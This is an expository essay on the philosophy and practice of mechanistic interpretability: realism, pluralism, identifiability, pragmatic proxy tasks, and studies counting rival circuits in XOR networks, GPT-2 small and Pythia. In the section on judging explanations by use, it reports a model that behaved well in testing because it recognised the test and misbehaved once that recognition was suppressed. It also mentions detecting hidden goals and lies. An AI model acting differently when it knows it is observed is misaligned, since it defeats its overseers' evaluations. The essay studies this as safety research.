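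Sun and Toneva also built networks that show how descriptions at two levels can both be informative. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each procedure. Four of the procedures start by sorting the list, and two look for duplicates. They then scored how hard it was to tell networks for different procedures apart by their internal activations, where 1 means impossible. The sorting procedures averaged 0.43 when compared with one another, but only 0.01 when compared with the other two. "It sorts the list first" therefore describes a similarity inside these networks, even though the four sorting procedures differ in their later steps.

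### Three grades of pluralism

Someone who says that a network has several right explanations may be making any of three claims. The mildest, which is consistent with realism, is that different questions have different answers. For example, the components that explain why GPT-2 small answered "Mary" rather than "John" may differ from those that explain why it answered with a name rather than a place.

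A stronger claim is that one question can have right answers at several levels. The two accounts of addition would be an example if the neurons' rules together turn the dials. The arguments about nested mechanisms and about the choice of variables both support it. Realists can accept this claim too, as long as the accounts at different levels are consistent.

The strongest claim is that contradictory answers at the same level can both be right. This would mean, for example, that GPT-2 small performs the IOI task entirely in its early layers and entirely in its late layers. Only this claim conflicts with realism, and the usual arguments for pluralism don't establish it. Every model is partial, but partial descriptions of one thing can be consistent, so this doesn't show that contradictory models can both be right. Researchers' goals explain only why they prefer one account to another. Even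 Mitchell explicitly rules out contradictions, on the grounds that all the sciences describe one world.

Sun and Toneva's result implies that two interpretations can both be valid even if neither is a more detailed version of the other, because any choice of variables counts as a level in their sense. These interpretations don't contradict each other, since each describes what the network computes under its own alignment map. We get a contradiction only if we leave out the maps and say that the network runs one algorithm and not the other.

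To defend contradictory answers, a pluralist needs another premise, such as that there is sometimes no fact about which account is right. Daniel Dennett argued for something like this in "Real Patterns" (1991). He held that a pattern in data is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. The description can contain errors, which we treat as noise. One person may therefore choose a short description with many errors, and another a longer description with few. Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact about which of their patterns is the real one.

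This is a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who also equate structure with compressibility but expect a network's behaviour to have only one ur-explanation. Without a rule for trading brevity against accuracy, compressibility doesn't single out one description. But Dennett's argument doesn't fully justify contradictory answers either. Where the two descriptions make different predictions about a network, a researcher can test which prediction is wrong. Both descriptions may be good approximations that fail in different places, and calling both right means accepting some error.

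Physicists accept errors of this kind when they model the atomic nucleus. In the liquid-drop model, protons and neutrons jostle like molecules in a fluid, while in the shell model each moves almost independently in its own orbit. Physicists use both because each explains things that the other doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the general difficulty the "problem of inconsistent models". Some pluralists, including Longino and Waters, expect such conflicts to be permanent because the world is complex or lacks an ordered structure. That is harder to argue for a neural network, which is complex but computes every value from earlier values by a known rule. And the world's complexity can explain why physicists need both models of the nucleus even if the two descriptions of the particles' motion are not both literally true.

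### Two formulations of mechanics

Classical mechanics looks like a better example of contradictory answers, because physicists treat its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations as equally correct. Consider a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, at a distance $q$ from its resting position. We write $\dot q$ for its velocity and $\ddot q$ for its acceleration. Newton's law gives

$$m\ddot q = -kq.$$

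The Lagrangian formulation describes the mass by its position and velocity. It starts from the difference between kinetic and potential energy, $L = \tfrac12 m\dot q^2 - \tfrac12 kq^2$, and applies a general equation to it:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot q}\right) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial q}, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{d}{dt}(m\dot q) = -kq.$$

The Hamiltonian formulation uses position and momentum, $p$, and starts from the sum of the energies, $H = p^2/2m + \tfrac12 kq^2$. It has two equations where the Lagrangian formulation has one:

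$$\dot q = \frac{p}{m}, \qquad \dot p = -kq.$$

The first of these gives $p = m\dot q$, and substituting that into the second gives Newton's law again. *31 Lectures on Geometric Mechanics* (2024) proves the same equivalence for any number of particles moving in a potential.

The two formulations use different variables and equations, but the rule $p = m\dot q$ translates between them at every moment. If a 2-kilogram mass moves at 3 metres per second, its momentum is 6 kilogram-metres per second. If we hit it so that its velocity rises to 4, its momentum rises to 8, and both formulations predict the same motion from then on. They therefore match at every intermediate state and under every intervention of this kind, whereas quicksort and mergesort match only in their final result.

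The translation doesn't always work. *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* (2018) describes the general version, which defines momentum as $p = \partial L/\partial\dot q$ and requires the system to be "hyperregular". Roughly, velocities and momenta must correspond one to one. If velocity appeared in $L$ only in the term $5\dot q$, the momentum would be 5 at every velocity, and we couldn't work out the velocity from the momentum.

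Even where the translation works, philosophers disagree about whether the formulations are one theory. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) distinguishes empirical equivalence (agreement about observations) from having the same interpretation. North (2009), in *The "Structure" of Physics*, argues that the formulations are not equivalent, because they attribute different structures to the space of possible states. Curiel (2011), in *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, also finds that the structures differ, and concludes that the Lagrangian one fits classical systems better. Barrett, in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, argues that the answer depends on how we understand each theory. Barrett's proof of equivalence covers only hyperregular systems. This excludes gauge theories, an important class, but Bradley (2025) argues that the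 proof can be extended to them.

Mechanics isn't a case of contradictory accounts that are both right under any of these views. If the formulations are two notations for one theory, they don't contradict each other. If they attribute different structures to the world, we can ask which structure is correct, as Curiel does. A pluralist could reply that neither is more correct, but the success of both formulations doesn't show that, so the pluralist would need a separate argument.

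The comparison still suggests how a researcher could show that two accounts of a neural network are notations for the same mechanism. The researcher would need a rule like $p = m\dot q$ that converts the states in one account into those in the other and keeps working after interventions.

### Does pluralism permit any account?

The main objection to pluralism is that it may leave us unable to reject any account. If two accounts of a network can both be right, someone who proposes a third can always say that it reflects a different perspective. Many pluralists answer that standards can depend on context without every account being equally valid, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which nevertheless calls the boundary between pluralism and relativism "contested and muddy".

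Pluralists can require any account of a neural network to pass causal tests, whatever its level or purpose. If two accounts seem to contradict each other, anyone who wants to keep both should either translate one into the other or state the conditions under which each holds.

An experiment on mice shows how causal tests can settle such a conflict. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* to argue that finding the parts that matter is not enough to explain how they work together. While a mouse waits to make a movement, cells in both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might maintain this activity alone, or the two might depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period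 ended. The results suggest that each half can maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

A researcher who had recorded from only one half might have concluded that the plan was stored there, and a colleague who had recorded from the other half would have disagreed. Each would have correctly described only part of the mechanism. Something similar can happen in language models, where later components sometimes compensate when a researcher ablates an attention head.

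Hu and colleagues also recommend treating the choice of level as a hypothesis. If a single neuron seems to carry some information, researchers should check whether other neurons carry it too. If a pattern across many neurons seems to explain a behaviour, they should check whether a few of those neurons are enough. This allows explanations at several levels, but each needs its own evidence.

These restrictions make pluralism much less likely to accept every account, but also harder to distinguish from realism. The editors of *Scientific Pluralism* concede that modest pluralism is difficult to tell apart from a sophisticated form of monism, the view that science aims at a single complete account. Hull, reviewing the book, largely agreed and doubted that serious alternatives are common in science. Biologists have proposed more than twenty explanations of why sex evolved, but the contributor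 who wrote about them examined only three. *How pluralistic is pluralism really* (2023) suggests that scientists can adopt pluralism as a short-term strategy while they work towards a unified understanding.

Deulofeu and Suárez (2023), in *Pluralism and complexity without integration*, disagree with that emphasis on unity. Using examples from biology, they argue that combining several accounts is sometimes neither desirable nor possible. If that is also true of neural networks, researchers may have to keep some accounts permanently separate, but separate accounts need not contradict each other. A pluralist who wants to keep both the early-layer and the late-layer account of GPT-2 small could show that they answer different questions, apply to different inputs, or describe two paths that both contribute. If none of these is true, and no translation connects the accounts, at least one account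 is wrong.

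## Two further views: the standards are too weak, or usefulness is enough

We can know that at least one of two explanations is wrong without knowing which. Some researchers conclude that the usual tests are too weak to decide between them, and want either better statistics or networks that are easier to explain. Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it supports the predictions and control people want from it. Neither group has to settle whether a network has one correct explanation or several.

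### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict what the photographs showed. The analysis tests thousands of places separately, so some pass by chance. With 10,000 places and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm at each, about ten will seem to respond even if none do. Researchers usually correct for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, but this analysis didn't include that correction.

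*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems. One demonstration uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights, so it has learned nothing. A search through its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews still found patterns that correlated with whether the review was favourable.

Correcting for the number of tests removes false findings of this kind. It doesn't help when several explanations fit a trained network equally well, because their fit is not due to chance.

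### Treating an explanation as an estimate

The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as something researchers estimate from data, as a pollster estimates support for a party. The researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer and how much weight each carries ($\mu$), which explanations are candidates ($\mathcal{E}$), and how to measure a wrong answer ($D$). The questions can be about ordinary outputs or about interventions, such as what the network would output if we set a certain activation to 1. The best candidate $e$ is the one with the lowest average error,

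$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big],$$

where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's actual answer to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation implies. The problem is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. If even the best candidate has a high error, the researcher is considering the wrong kind of explanation.

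Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) equals $1 - L_\mu$ when every question is an interchange intervention, all questions carry equal weight, and a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0. Researchers estimate IIA from a sample of interventions but usually report it without a margin of error.

A small example in the paper shows how much the choice of questions matters. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals $X$. The candidate circuits are A alone, B alone, both units, and neither, and we test each by setting the units outside it to 0. If we ask only about ordinary outputs, A alone, B alone, and both units together all reproduce the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and only an arbitrary preference could break the tie, because the two units do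 the same thing.

Suppose we also test the circuits by setting one unit to 1. With $X = 0$ and A set to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B implies an output of 0, so it fails. The circuit that contains only A fails in the same way when we set B to 1. Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every case, but we had excluded it by preferring smaller circuits.

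As long as some candidate explanation passes every test perfectly, adding tests can only rule out rivals, so a researcher can't make an explanation unique by using fewer tests. Richer interventions help most when the network has redundant pathways, as this one does. When the candidates are so flexible that many fit, the researcher instead has to limit which explanations count as candidates.

If several explanations remain after all this, the researcher should report all of them. They should also report how the results vary with the data and the analysis settings, and compare the results with explicit alternatives, such as those the same method gives on an untrained network. For GPT-2 small, they would publish both the early-layer and the late-layer account, with the settings that produce each.

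Such reports would also make overclaiming harder. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half the claims could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. In a typical case, researchers change a component, see the behaviour change, and call the component "the" circuit, although another component might have the same effect.

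Realists can accept the statistical proposal, because someone who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Pluralists can accept it too, because researchers with different purposes will choose different questions, and the best answer to each question then depends on the network.

### Will stricter standards ever leave one explanation?

Stricter standards may not single out one explanation. In the example with two units, we knew which interventions to try. In a large network, a redundant pathway may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose it. Méloux and colleagues add that many interpretability questions are computationally hard, which may fundamentally limit what researchers can establish. They also doubt that simplicity can decide among the remaining explanations, since it seems wrong to reject an entirely different one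 because it has one more node.

This problem is worse when explanations are approximate, as explanations of real networks usually are. New questions are then no longer guaranteed only to remove rival explanations. One explanation may do better on ordinary inputs and another on interventions, in which case the choice between them depends on how much weight the researcher gives to each kind of test.

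The reply is that researchers can learn a lot without reaching a single explanation. If every circuit that passes the tests contains the same attention head, they have good grounds for including that head, even though the rest of the explanation is uncertain. This is a sensible way to report evidence, but it won't satisfy a realist who wants to know the whole mechanism.

### Training networks that admit fewer explanations

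Researchers can also change the network. Srinivas argues in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that training rewards correct outputs and leaves much of the network's internals arbitrary. For example, researchers often judge an input's importance by its gradient, which measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The functions $f_1(x) = x$ and $f_2(x) = x + \sin(2\pi x)$ agree at every whole number, but their gradients there are 1 and about 7.3. Someone who compared them only at whole numbers would see identical outputs but judge the input much more important to the second function.

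Srinivas recommends training networks to be smooth, which would penalise the wiggles in $f_2$ and make gradients less arbitrary. Srinivas sees the same arbitrariness in features. Nonlinearities limit it at the neurons, but Srinivas would rather build structure into the network than rely on whatever structure arises. Which constraint would work best for features is still an open question.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built such structure into a full language model, Steerling-8B. They first assembled a library of more than 33,000 concepts that people can recognise, and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. Just before the model's final step they inserted a module that represents these concepts. The score $\ell_y$ of each possible output token $y$ is then a sum,

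$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts leave out. If "cooking" contributes 3, "Italy" contributes 1.5 and the remainder is 0.5, the score is 5, and removing the cooking contribution lowers it to exactly 2. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's latents, these terms are part of the network's own computation.

The loss in performance seems modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models, the penalty from the concept module was small and did not grow with scale across a thousandfold range of training computation.

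The guarantee covers only part of the model, though. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to explain every neuron or attention head, so researchers could still give rival accounts of how the earlier layers detect that a text is about cooking. A concept's label can also be incomplete. A direction labelled "sports" might carry information about gender as well, and the sum would still be exact.

Training more readable models also doesn't help explain networks that already exist. If two accounts of GPT-2 small conflict, training a new model to do the IOI task won't show which is right, because the new model may do it differently. Leo Gao of OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to have sparse circuits, and could explain behaviours about as complex as IOI with half a dozen neurons and attention channels.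 The original IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. Gao expects researchers can extend the method to existing models, but so far the comparison is between different networks.

### Judging explanations by their use

Méloux and colleagues connect the pragmatists' attitude to the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein. For van Fraassen, an explanation answers a particular "why" question, and the context determines what counts as a good answer. Achinstein based his account on the act of explaining, in which one person tries to make another understand something, so an explanation that works for one audience may fail with another.

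The emphasis on control comes from James Woodward's work. In his account, an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. This is a demanding kind of usefulness, and a pragmatist who wants that much control has to care about the mechanism.

Interpretability teams have adopted a more practical version. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in late 2025 that its team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, partly because progress had been disappointing. The team now measures its work by proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on current models that stand in for a larger safety goal. Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

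Their leading example is an experiment by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. In testing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 per cent of the time, largely because it recognised that it was being tested. The researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The researchers only partly understood the model, and their simple method did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years.

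Pragmatists can still seek understanding. The Google DeepMind team counts finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model as a proxy task. A researcher can also use a mechanistic claim to predict the result of an intervention and then check the prediction. But the team would judge even an attempt at complete reverse-engineering by what it achieves on such tasks, not by how closely it approximates the network's activations.

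### Will it work on the next input?

The Sonnet experiment also shows why a pragmatist can't always ignore rival explanations. The subtraction may have removed the model's awareness of the test and so exposed a fault that was already there. Or the direction may have included something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the fault. Google DeepMind considers the second possibility unlikely but worth checking. Both explanations fit the 8 per cent figure, but only the first implies that the original tests had missed a real danger.

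Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task tells us about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, a flaw in an explanation that the proxy task missed might first show up when people start using the model.

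This has already happened with sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind expected a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's activations) to generalise better to unfamiliar data if it used a few readable latents. That turned out to be mostly false. Pragmatists can fairly say that a proxy task revealed the failure, whereas the team had learned little from measuring reconstruction error. Joshi and colleagues can reply that the probes had done well on familiar data, so success there was not enough.

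Pragmatists recommend testing on different kinds of data and looking for ways a proxy could mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" might score perfectly on a test and still miss every subtler lie. Pragmatists can add that an account of the mechanism is also tested on a limited set of inputs, but such an account can tell us where to expect failures. Someone who knows that a calculator stores eight digits can predict that it will fail on a nine-digit sum, which they couldn't do just from checking its answers to short sums.

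Gao compares fixes that nobody understands to changing a program's settings at random until it works, so that nobody can tell when it will break again. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replies that no person could keep all the details of a large model in mind, and that one would need all of them to be sure nothing hidden undermines an explanation. The commenter asks how ambitious researchers differ from pragmatists if they settle for good but incomplete arguments.

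The difference may depend on how precise an explanation the task requires. Joshi and colleagues point out that a two-class linear classifier works equally well on any reversible linear blend of the underlying features. Steering a model requires the right group of directions, but not each one separately. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual features, because otherwise the edit will change something else. Rival feature sets may therefore be harmless to someone building a classifier but a serious problem for someone editing the model.

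### The questions of fact

How much any of this matters in practice depends on evidence about real networks. Realists, pluralists, statistical reformers and pragmatists all need answers to the same questions:

- Do incompatible explanations survive strict tests, or only lenient ones? If strict interventions usually leave one, better standards are enough.
- Are the survivors really different? Circuits or feature dictionaries that look unlike each other may describe one computation in different terms.
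- How freely may a researcher match activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm? With enough freedom, a wrong algorithm could pass, and a perfect score would mean little.
- Can an explanation predict a network's outputs while getting its mechanism wrong, and does it then fail on new inputs? If this is rare, pragmatists lose little by ignoring the mechanism.

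## How many circuits pass the usual tests

To find out how many circuits pass a test, a researcher has to try every candidate, which is feasible only in a very small network. Méloux and colleagues trained such a network, with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of three neurons each, to compute exclusive or (XOR). They then searched it exhaustively for explanations made of logic gates such as AND and OR.

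The table works through the two XOR formulas mentioned earlier, "A or B, but not both" (formula 1) and "A without B, or B without A" (formula 2).

| A | B | Step: A or B | Step: A and B | Result of formula 1 | Step: A without B | Step: B without A | Result of formula 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
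| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas' steps differ most clearly when the inputs are equal. In formula 2, both steps are 0 whether the inputs are both 0 or both 1, so the rest of the computation receives the same values in either case. In formula 1, both steps are 0 in one case and 1 in the other. If we knew which activations held the steps, we could check whether those activations differ between the two cases.

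### Starting from the circuit or from the algorithm

Researchers often find a circuit first and then ask what algorithm it runs. Méloux and colleagues did this and found 85 circuits that perfectly reproduced a network's behaviour. They then found, on average, 535.8 valid ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates, or about 45,500 interpretations in all.

One circuit can have several interpretations because reading a neuron as a logic gate requires choosing which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2 in the four rows of the truth table. The neuron is an OR gate if the cutoff is 0.5 and an AND gate if it is 1.5. The gates together have to compute XOR, which limits the choices, but many combinations can remain. Two interpretations count separately even if they differ in a single gate, so the total is not a count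 of substantially different algorithms.

The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues assigned an algorithm's steps to groups of neurons in different ways and tested each mapping with interchange interventions. For two candidate algorithms, they found 159 minimal mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). This search is more demanding, but it still didn't settle which algorithm the network used, or where.

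As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic functions at once tended to reduce the number, but not to one. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in a larger network that recognises handwritten digits, so the problem isn't limited to networks trained on logic functions.

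But a high count can exaggerate the disagreement. If ten connections make no difference to the output, a circuit can include or omit each of them, which gives 1,024 perfect circuits around a single mechanism. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026), a workshop paper on similar networks, supports this reading. It confirmed that wider layers have many more equivalent circuits, but on simpler tasks the networks collapsed to one causal pathway with more and more redundant circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit.

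The 159 mappings are harder to explain by redundant connections, because they are minimal and belong to two different algorithms. They are therefore better evidence that incompatible explanations can pass a fairly strict test.

### Trying to break a tie

The series of posts "Which Circuit Is It?" (2026) continued the work with small XOR networks. After a complete search, two subcircuits, numbered 34 and 44, stood out among those that got every answer right. Testing them with random noise added to the inputs, or with unfamiliar inputs such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), didn't show which was better. In a network trained without noise, the same tests did separate the leading candidates, but one subcircuit performed better with noise and another with unfamiliar inputs.

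In the third post, *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, the experimenters changed the values of individual neurons and compared the effect on the subcircuit with the effect on the full network. When they changed neurons inside the subcircuit to values in the normal range, subcircuit 34 tracked the network slightly better than subcircuit 44. With extreme values, most subcircuits passed, probably because this network's neurons level off at high and low inputs and so respond similarly to all extreme values.

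They also changed neurons outside the subcircuits, which shouldn't affect the output if the subcircuit is the whole explanation. Values in the normal range had little effect, but extreme values changed the network's output in ways that no subcircuit predicted. How much this counts against the subcircuits is debatable, since the network never produces such values by itself.

The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, reports the clearest result, from experiments that moved whole groups of activations between runs on different inputs. Several subcircuits had perfect scores for being sufficient and necessary for the right answer. Subcircuit 34 alone scored highest in tests that restored or corrupted everything outside the subcircuit. However, subcircuit 34 is a set of neurons that can be wired together in several ways. The leading wirings all had the same scores, including some that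 were not contained in one another.

Better interventions reduced the number of candidates, but more than one explanation remained even in a network small enough to search completely.

### One language model, thousands of analyses

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which are connections that carry one component's output through the residual stream to a later component. Any subset of these edges is a possible circuit, so there are too many circuits to try them all. Researchers instead use software to pick out a promising subset, and they have to choose the software's settings.

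In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six ways in which ablation experiments vary and retested three published circuits. The faithfulness scores depended heavily on the details of the method, and a more precise method made the well-known IOI circuit look much less faithful than its discoverers had reported.

Mahale used the software library from that work and varied seven choices together: the objective that guides the search, the type of ablation, the altered prompts that supply replacement activations, the metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed. Every run with one of the objectives crashed, leaving 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a result.

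A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers dominate it and how large it is. The flip rate is the probability that two combinations chosen at random give different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations give statement $c$, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}.$$

For example, suppose five of ten analysts say "early layers", four say "late layers" and one says "middle layers". Of the 45 pairs of analysts, 10 agree on "early" and 6 on "late". The other 29 disagree, so the flip rate is 29/45, or 64 per cent. In Mahale's study the flip rate was 73.2 per cent. For the median pair of circuits, only 4 per cent of the edges in either circuit were in both. Fixing the metric, the most influential of the seven choices, still left a flip rate of 59.4 per cent.

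### How much of the disagreement is about size

The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and the largest were mostly in the early layers. The most common statement, with 41.1 per cent of the results, described a widely distributed circuit dominated by early layers. The next most common, with 28.5 per cent, described a sparse circuit dominated by late layers.

These two statements could both be true, although Mahale regards them as contradictory. A model's ten strongest edges could lie mostly in late layers and its ten thousand strongest mostly in early ones, and both lists could still describe one mechanism, because a circuit dominated by early layers can also contain late edges.

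To remove the effect of size, Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges and considered only which layers dominated. The flip rate fell to 27.1 per cent on average, but it depended on size. At 5,000 edges and at 10,000 edges, every circuit received the same statement. At each size from 10 to 2,000 edges, between 34 and 58 per cent of pairs received different ones. The statements therefore differed only for the smaller circuits, which are easier for people to understand.

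The discovery software does better than chance. Mahale drew random circuits of the same sizes as the discovered ones, and 42.3 per cent of the random pairs received different statements, compared with 27.5 per cent of the discovered pairs. The advantage comes from circuits with 200 edges or fewer. Larger random circuits are spread so evenly over the model that nearly all of them receive the same statement, which makes them a poor comparison.

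The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance, so the headline numbers are unlikely to reflect a convenient choice of analysis. The bigger worry is that more than half the combinations dropped out, unevenly across metrics. For comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the circuit harms the model, 3,947 of 3,960 combinations remained. Only 877 remained for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit does by itself. As a result, just over half of the circuits in the comparison passed a test that a circuit can pass without being able to do the task.

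### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits can differ in most of their edges without being different mechanisms. Makou, Niu and colleagues studied this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. For example, the prompt contains "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C" again, and the model has to produce "D". They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data. For each model, they ran the discovery software three times on each band and three times on a mixed control condition, which gave 75 circuits in total.

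The software starts with the full model and tests one edge at a time. It swaps the edge's activation for the one from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated "A B C". If the output changes by less than a threshold, the software removes the edge.

Circuits for rare and common words differed, and in the four larger models the rare-word circuits were bigger. But two runs on the same frequency band also gave different circuits. In the largest model, the overlap averaged 38.5 per cent within a band and 36.6 per cent between bands, so most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency. The differences between rare-word and common-word circuits are therefore not enough to establish that the models process rare words by a separate mechanism.

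Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in the circuits for only one band and added them to the core that all the circuits shared. These edges improved performance on the other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own, which suggests that they did nothing special for rare words. Only 1 or 2 per cent of these band-specific edges turned up in all three runs. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band also worked when the researchers substituted them for activations from another.

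A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models on a task with two rules, in which a cue indicates whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from memory. Direct ablations showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the procedure that gave the negative result detected the difference in all six.

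The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rare words scored 92.1 per cent on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7 per cent on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Results from a second task, on subject-verb agreement, support that explanation. In that task, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models. The tests couldn't detect specialisation at particular word positions or among the features inside a component.

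Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of each component in it, including edges that the circuit itself leaves out. In one study, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own edges. Some circuits therefore probably pass the usual tests because the tests include edges the circuits leave out.

### Are the GPT-2 circuits interchangeable too?

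Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits can't all be versions of one mechanism, because they get different examples right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60 per cent of examples, which is close to chance. If two circuits are each right on 73 per cent of examples and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree about 61 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015 for these circuits.

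This shows that the circuits are not interchangeable, but it's weak evidence that GPT-2 small has several mechanisms. The smallest circuits were right on only about 51 per cent of examples, which is no better than chance if the test is which of the two names scores higher. Two circuits that perform at chance will often disagree, whatever the model does.

The larger circuits are a better test because their accuracy rose to 95 per cent. Their remaining mistakes still had almost nothing in common. The circuits may work differently, or each may be a copy of the same mechanism with different edges missing. Comparing right and wrong answers can't distinguish these possibilities.

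The two studies also differ in ways that could explain their results, so both could be right about the circuits they studied. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. Their copying task may also be simpler than IOI.

### Two perfect circuits with little in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that perform well and share as few edges as possible, since circuits that do the task badly can't show that a model has two ways of doing it well. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They also set every edge outside the circuit to zero so that those edges couldn't contribute.

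In GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits for IOI, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right name every time, but they had only 96 edges in common, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. The pairs for eight other tasks were similar, with accuracies above 91 per cent and overlaps of at most 11 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has many mechanisms for one task, all active in normal operation, and that looking for a single one is a mistake.

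The paper's own measurements give some reason to doubt that the model contains two independent mechanisms. Removing the first circuit cut accuracy to 46 per cent, even though the remaining model included all of the second circuit except the 96 edges they share, and the second circuit works perfectly by itself. Removing the second circuit had the same effect. If the mechanisms were independent, each should have kept working without the other. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or each circuit works only when the rest of the model is turned off.

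Twenty runs of the search produced circuits that together used 7,382 edges, only 11 of which were in all twenty circuits. Those 11 edges alone still scored over 90 per cent, and three of them alone scored 86.7 per cent. These three edges form a chain from the input through the first MLP to an attention head in a late layer, and then to the output. When Chen and colleagues banned them, the search no longer found good circuits for the full task.

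They did find good circuits without the three edges when they split the IOI prompts into two kinds by the order of the names. But within each kind, the answer is always in the same place. In "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the answer is the first name, Mary, so a circuit that always picks the first name would be right on every prompt of that kind. It would fail on the full task, so it isn't a rival explanation of how GPT-2 small does IOI.

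The three-edge circuit may also work differently from the full model. It has no edge that could direct the attention head to particular words, so the head probably attends equally to all of them. The circuit could still find the answer by counting, because John occurs twice in the prompt and Mary once. If GPT-2 small still ranks "Mary" above "John" in prompts where each name occurs twice, it can't be relying on counting alone.

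Chen and colleagues also found dissimilar circuits with a different search method that had no penalty for overlap. When the IOI circuits only had to give the right name, the least similar pair had an overlap of 6.4 per cent. When they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, this rose to 34 per cent, so the stricter target made the circuits more alike but still far from identical.

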